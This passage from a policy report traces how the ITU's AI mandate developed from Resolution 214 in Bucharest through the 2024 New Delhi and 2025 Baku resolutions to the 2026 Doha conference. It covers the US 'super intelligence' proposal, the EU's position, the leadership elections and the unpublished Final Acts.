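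The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because the total, 651.7 million francs, is net of a planned saving of 7.4 million. AI has no budget line in this table, though it could fit under several priorities, since a network operator's software belongs to infrastructure and a health service's software to applications. The members kept the basic unit of their contributions at 318,000 francs, so any large new AI programme would need money from other work or from outside sponsors, which AI for Good had found.

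AI does appear in a background analysis attached to the same resolution. The analysis lists AI, the Internet of Things and quantum computing as three technologies that are "becoming more sophisticated and widespread". The members took note of this analysis but did not adopt it as part of the plan.

The plan's more general wording can cover AI. The plan commits the ITU to helping members with "new and emerging telecommunication/ICT services and technologies" and to setting "international technical standards for new and emerging telecommunications/ICTs". The second phrase gives the study groups a clearer basis for AI standards than anything in Resolution 214. The Council can also adjust the plan between conferences, so it could give AI more weight before the 2026 conference.

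### Two readings of the result

American business was pleased with the outcome. The United States Council for International Business, USCIB (2022), had been wary of ITU work on AI because it feared that badly scoped policies could "stifle innovation" and favour some technologies over others. But since many members wanted to do something about AI, it supported a resolution about making networks more efficient and extending access to them. Barbara Wanner, its vice-president for ICT policy, attended the conference and thanked the US government for its "effective advocacy". USCIB had a commercial interest in a narrow mandate, so its satisfaction is good evidence that American companies thought they had got one. It was less successful on the Internet working group, which it had wanted to open to Sector Members.

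Global Partners Digital agreed that Resolution 214 would not change the ITU's mandate. It expected modest effects, such as new guidance documents and toolkits. But it thought governments might use the resolution to push for more, as had happened with the Internet of Things, and might try to bring in technical standards that other bodies were already developing.

The wording supports that concern, because the members did not define "core competencies", the list of permitted work begins with "including", and the text omits both the 2018 exclusion and CEPT's sentence about ethics. A government that wants the ITU to do more can present its proposal as a continuation of existing work, and opponents will have to show why it does not fit. Global Partners Digital expected the next attempts to expand the ITU's role in AI at the 2024 standardization assembly and the 2025 development conference. It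 thought both would probably pass their own AI resolutions because Bucharest had passed one.

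## From Bucharest to Doha: how the AI mandate was used and reopened

As Global Partners Digital had predicted, the ITU's standardization assembly adopted an AI resolution in 2024 and its development conference adopted one in 2025. Both resolutions stayed close to telecommunications, but the secretariat's AI work extended much further, into schools, farming and the UN's new forum on AI governance. Most of the wording of Resolution 214 had come from a draft by the United States and Canada. When members reopened the resolution in Doha in November 2026, the United States proposed banning part of the secretariat's AI work.

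### The New Delhi resolution

The standardization assembly met in New Delhi from 15 to 24 October 2024. It received AI proposals from the Asia-Pacific group, the RCC, and Australia, Canada and the United States together. According to the Internet Society's chart of the outcomes, *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), several proposals would have given ITU-T a broad scope for AI standards. The adopted text is limited to AI that supports telecommunications/ICTs, for example by running a network, saving energy or improving security.

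In that text, ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), the New Delhi assembly instructs the study groups to continue "applying AI to telecommunications/ICTs" when they write standards, and to update existing standards as the technology changes. This filled the gap that Resolution 214 had left on technical standards. The New Delhi resolution shares its number with the Plenipotentiary Conference's older resolution on Internet Protocol networks.

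Much of the wording comes from Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024), which the three governments offered as a complement to Resolution 214. The final version is looser than their draft. They had wanted the study groups to work "within their mandates and core competencies", but the assembly removed "and core competencies". It also changed "multimedia services and applications" to "services and applications", a much broader category, and added two references to trustworthiness, a subject negotiators had cut from the AI resolution in Bucharest.

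These changes make the limit a little weaker than the Internet Society suggested. A study group still has to connect its AI work to telecommunications/ICTs, and it takes up only what members bring to it.

States that wanted more digital work from ITU-T also got some of it through other New Delhi resolutions, including one on digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). The Internet Society warned that this subject covers many technologies and overlaps with the work of other UN bodies. The ITU now coordinates GENIE.AI, an open generative AI system used as a testbed for digital public infrastructure standards, so an AI project can draw support from a resolution on another subject.

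The New Delhi resolution also invites members to monitor the ITU's AI activities through an existing Council working group. That group follows up on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development. The invitation includes Sector Members and universities, which cannot join the Council's Internet group.

A 2024 proposal called for the Council to set up a separate ad hoc group on AI. The outcome of the proposal is unclear, but the existing group continued to handle AI. The Secretary-General sent that group ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) for its January 2026 meeting.

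### The Baku resolution

The development conference met in Baku in November 2025. Egypt, Kuwait and seven African states, among them South Africa and Tanzania, submitted a draft on "AI for Development" on 18 November, according to a document list from the ITU (2025). That phrase could cover almost any use of AI in a poor country, such as diagnosing disease or marking exams. The conference adopted a resolution with a narrower title, "Artificial intelligence technologies in telecommunication development", which is Resolution 91 in ITU's *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Final Report*.

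MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that Egypt addressed the concerns of regional groups and countries before the conference reached consensus. This may explain the new title. Under the resolution, the Development Sector gives technical assistance and training, mainly to developing countries. MEA Tech Watch calls it a "binding recommendation", although ITU resolutions do not bind governments. Egypt also got AI onto the agenda of the Sector's study group on digital transformation, which Egypt is due to chair from 2026 to 2029.

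In the first projects under the Baku resolution, ITU staff use machine learning to work out where networks are missing and how to build them more cheaply. They have also made a chatbot that answers questions using the ITU's own material on infrastructure.

### What the secretariat reported in 2026

Bogdan-Martin's fullest account of this work is ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), dated 30 March. In 2025 she ordered a review of all the ITU's AI activities. Staff found more than 100 and judged whether to expand, keep or end each one. The report does not give the number they marked for closure, but it refers the Council to a separate request for more money.

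The ITU also counts over 470 AI standards and related publications. That figure includes documents still in development and publications that are not standards, so the number of finished standards is lower. The count also comes from an agency that was asking for funds. Even so, the range of subjects is wide:

- Study Group 13, on future networks, is working on how AI agents communicate and on a way to benchmark generative AI in telecommunications.
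- Study Group 17, on security, is drafting standards on threats from AI agents and on how to verify an agent's identity.
- Study Group 5 has a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems.
- Study Group 21, on multimedia, has a new standard on "embodied" AI, which includes robots.

Most of these subjects are clearly about networks or media. The work on agents is the closest the ITU comes to current concerns about AI safety, and it came to the ITU as a security question.

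The ITU's development work is further removed from telecommunications. The ITU, Google's charitable arm and another foundation plan to set up AI clubs for pupils aged 10 to 18 in five African countries. The ITU is also working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on an AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho. The Lesotho project has little to do with networks, but it fits the clause in Resolution 214 on working with other UN agencies.

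Some ideas that members had resisted or dropped came back as secretariat projects. Members disagreed over a proposed AI Readiness Index in Dubai in 2018, and the ITU now has an AI Readiness Framework for assessing how prepared countries and industries are to use AI. The 2022 conference left out the African group's proposed toolkit for governments, but the ITU now describes its readiness work as a "capacity-building toolkit". The new versions may be quite different from the earlier proposals, but staff did not need a specific instruction to produce them.

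Training in AI governance is harder to fit under the 2022 wording. In October 2025 the ITU launched a course called "AI governance in practice" in Geneva, with participants from 33 countries, and later repeated it in Asia-Pacific, Africa and the Americas. The course covers ethics, cybersecurity and law, and participants draft five-year plans for governing AI. It helps officials decide what their country's AI rules should contain, although the ITU does not write the rules itself. This is close to the "regulatory guidance" that the United States had wanted to exclude in 2018.

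### Authority from the General Assembly

The ITU's most prominent role in AI governance came from the UN General Assembly. According to ANCOM, Romania's communications regulator, the Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025 as a forum for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share experience. The same resolution, 79/325, created the International Scientific Panel on AI.

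The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office share the secretariat of the panel and the Dialogue. The ITU helped select the panel, which held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026. The ITU and UNESCO also coordinated the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. According to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), the summit and a related forum drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries that week.

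A second task came from the General Assembly's twenty-year review of WSIS. As CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports, governments asked the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map the training that UN bodies already offer and find the gaps. The ITU and UNESCO run that group, which coordinates over 60 UN bodies.

The ITU bases its AI work on "multiple ITU and United Nations (UN) resolutions" without assigning each activity to one of them. From the texts, the main sources of authority are roughly these:

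| Activity | Main authority |
| --- | --- |
| AI for Good and work with other UN agencies | Resolution 214 |
| Standards for AI in networks | New Delhi resolution |
| Technical assistance and training for developing countries | Resolution 214 and the Baku resolution |
| Secretariat of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
| Mapping the UN's AI training | General Assembly resolution 80/173 |

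The secretariat role gives the ITU no power to regulate AI. Its staff organise meetings and support the scientists, while governments decide what to do with the results. But the ITU was now helping to run the UN's main discussion of AI governance, a subject that states had kept out of Resolution 214. Global Partners Digital had expected governments to stretch the Bucharest text, but much of the expansion came from another body to which the same governments belong.

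### Six proposals to amend Resolution 214

In the CircleID article *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, Anthony Rutkowski counted six proposals on Resolution 214 among the 287 contributions to the Doha conference. They came from the United States, the African group, CEPT, Australia, the Arab States, and China with India and Vietnam. He called all of them modest except the American one.

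According to Rutkowski, the United States wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the resolution, remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. His title makes clear that he wanted to keep the resolution as it was, and he regarded the 2022 text as a global consensus.

President Trump introduced the new name in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said that US government documents would from then on call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) reported that he hoped the rest of the world would follow. He also promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it. The American proposal, posted on 25 October, put both the name and the policy into an ITU text.

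The name would have caused a practical problem. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system that is better than people at nearly everything. Much of the ITU's work is on far simpler software, such as a program that predicts when a phone mast will be busy. A delegate could have argued that a resolution on super intelligence no longer covered such programs.

The ban would have mattered more. It revived the exclusion that had blocked agreement in 2018 and that the United States had left out of its own draft in 2022. In 2024 the United States was still working with Australia and Canada on a text that welcomed dialogue about the "opportunities and potential challenges" of AI. Neither country joined the new American proposal, and Australia submitted its own.

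A ban on supporting AI governance would probably have ended the ITU's governance course. The ITU would also have been helping to run a Global Dialogue on AI Governance despite a ban from its own highest conference. In March 2026 the United States had proposed leaving the ITU's Constitution and Convention unchanged and making any changes of direction through resolutions, so it clearly saw Resolution 214 as the place to set this limit.

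Opponents of the ban had a stronger position than in 2018, because a deadlock would now have left the Bucharest text in force, along with all the secretariat's work under it. The United States therefore needed other governments to agree to the ban, and they could block it by refusing.

### The European position

The European Union had agreed on its position in June, well before Trump's speech. In the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), ministers supported the ITU's work with other UN agencies on "trustworthy and human-centric AI", and named the AI for Good summits as an example. They wanted this work to build on the aims of regional laws such as the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk.

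Like the Americans, the Europeans wanted the ITU to stay within its mandate and avoid duplicating other organisations. But the EU wanted the ITU's decisions to be consistent with existing rules on AI, including the EU's own, whereas the United States wanted the ITU to have nothing to do with such rules. The EU's position was also a change for Europe, since in 2022 CEPT had wanted to put many ethical issues outside the ITU's mandate.

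The EU's support did not include more money from governments, as its ministers wanted no nominal increase in the unit on which members' contributions are based. If other members agreed, the secretariat would have to pay for new AI work with savings or sponsors' money.

### The elections in Doha

The conference opened on 9 November 2026. Bogdan-Martin won a second term with 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Her total is not comparable with the 139 votes she received in 2022, because this time she had no opponent. The lack of an opponent is more informative than the vote total, since it means that neither Russia nor any other critic of the multistakeholder model put up a candidate against her.

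Adel Darwish of Bahrain became Deputy Secretary-General. Seizo Onoe of Japan will head the standardization bureau and Eric Fournier of France the radiocommunication bureau. Nele Leosk of Estonia unexpectedly defeated the incumbent head of the development bureau, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe. She will be responsible for carrying out the Baku resolution, which African states had helped to propose, and no African now holds any of the five top posts.

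Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, wrote that the results left democratic nations in control of the ITU's leadership. That oversimplifies the results, since Bahrain is a monarchy whose king appoints the government. Bahrain had also argued in 2018 against a resolution that narrowed the ITU's role in AI. Alexander is a former US official who managed the handover of US oversight of ICANN, and she thinks the American side largely won the dispute over Internet governance.

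Her evidence on Russia is better. Four years after Russia's losses in Bucharest, member states again kept it off the ITU Council and the board that interprets the radio treaty. China won seats on both. Alexander also noted that Europe and the Trump administration were cooperating at the ITU despite poor relations elsewhere. They could evidently work together on elections while disagreeing about AI ethics.

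### What the members agreed

The conference ended on 27 November. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the priorities that delegates adopted. On AI, the ITU is to promote "secure and interoperable use", support international standards and best practices that make ICTs more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. Another priority covers "AI-enabled" cities and villages. *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026) says the conference expanded the ITU's work on AI.

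The emphasis on efficiency and skills was already present in Bucharest. Security and standards are more prominent than they were in Resolution 214, but ITU-T was already working on both, so the members may mostly have been recognising work their own study groups had begun. Gibson's list refers to "AI technologies" and not to super intelligence, which suggests that the American name was not widely adopted. The list also contains no ban on governance work, but that is weaker evidence because a list of priorities would not normally include prohibitions.

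Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 took part and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The 21 that attended without signing did not necessarily object, since a delegation may also lack the formal authority to sign or have already gone home.

The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the closing day but restricted them to authorised users, so in early December 2026 the public could not see what the conference had done to Resolution 214. It was unclear whether the phrase "core competencies" had survived, whether the new language on standards was in that resolution or another one, and whether the United States had obtained a milder version of its ban.

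The same applies to the plan that will replace the 2024–2027 strategic plan. The ITU Council endorsed a revised draft at its April–May session (ITU, 2026) and sent it to Doha. The United States then proposed changes to Resolution 71, to which the plan is attached. Without the adopted text, nobody outside the membership can tell whether AI now has a place in the plan or its own funding.

There is also no public result on the ITRs. Before the conference, some states wanted to reopen negotiations on the treaty, which had split the members in 2012, while others wanted to end its review. The EU opposed both a new treaty conference and any substantive revision. Alexander wrote a week before the conference ended that open battles over Internet governance seemed to be fading, but members had also submitted proposals on Internet addresses, domain name security and the cost of connecting networks.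 As CircleID noted, the ITU's closing announcement does not explain how the conference resolved any of them.
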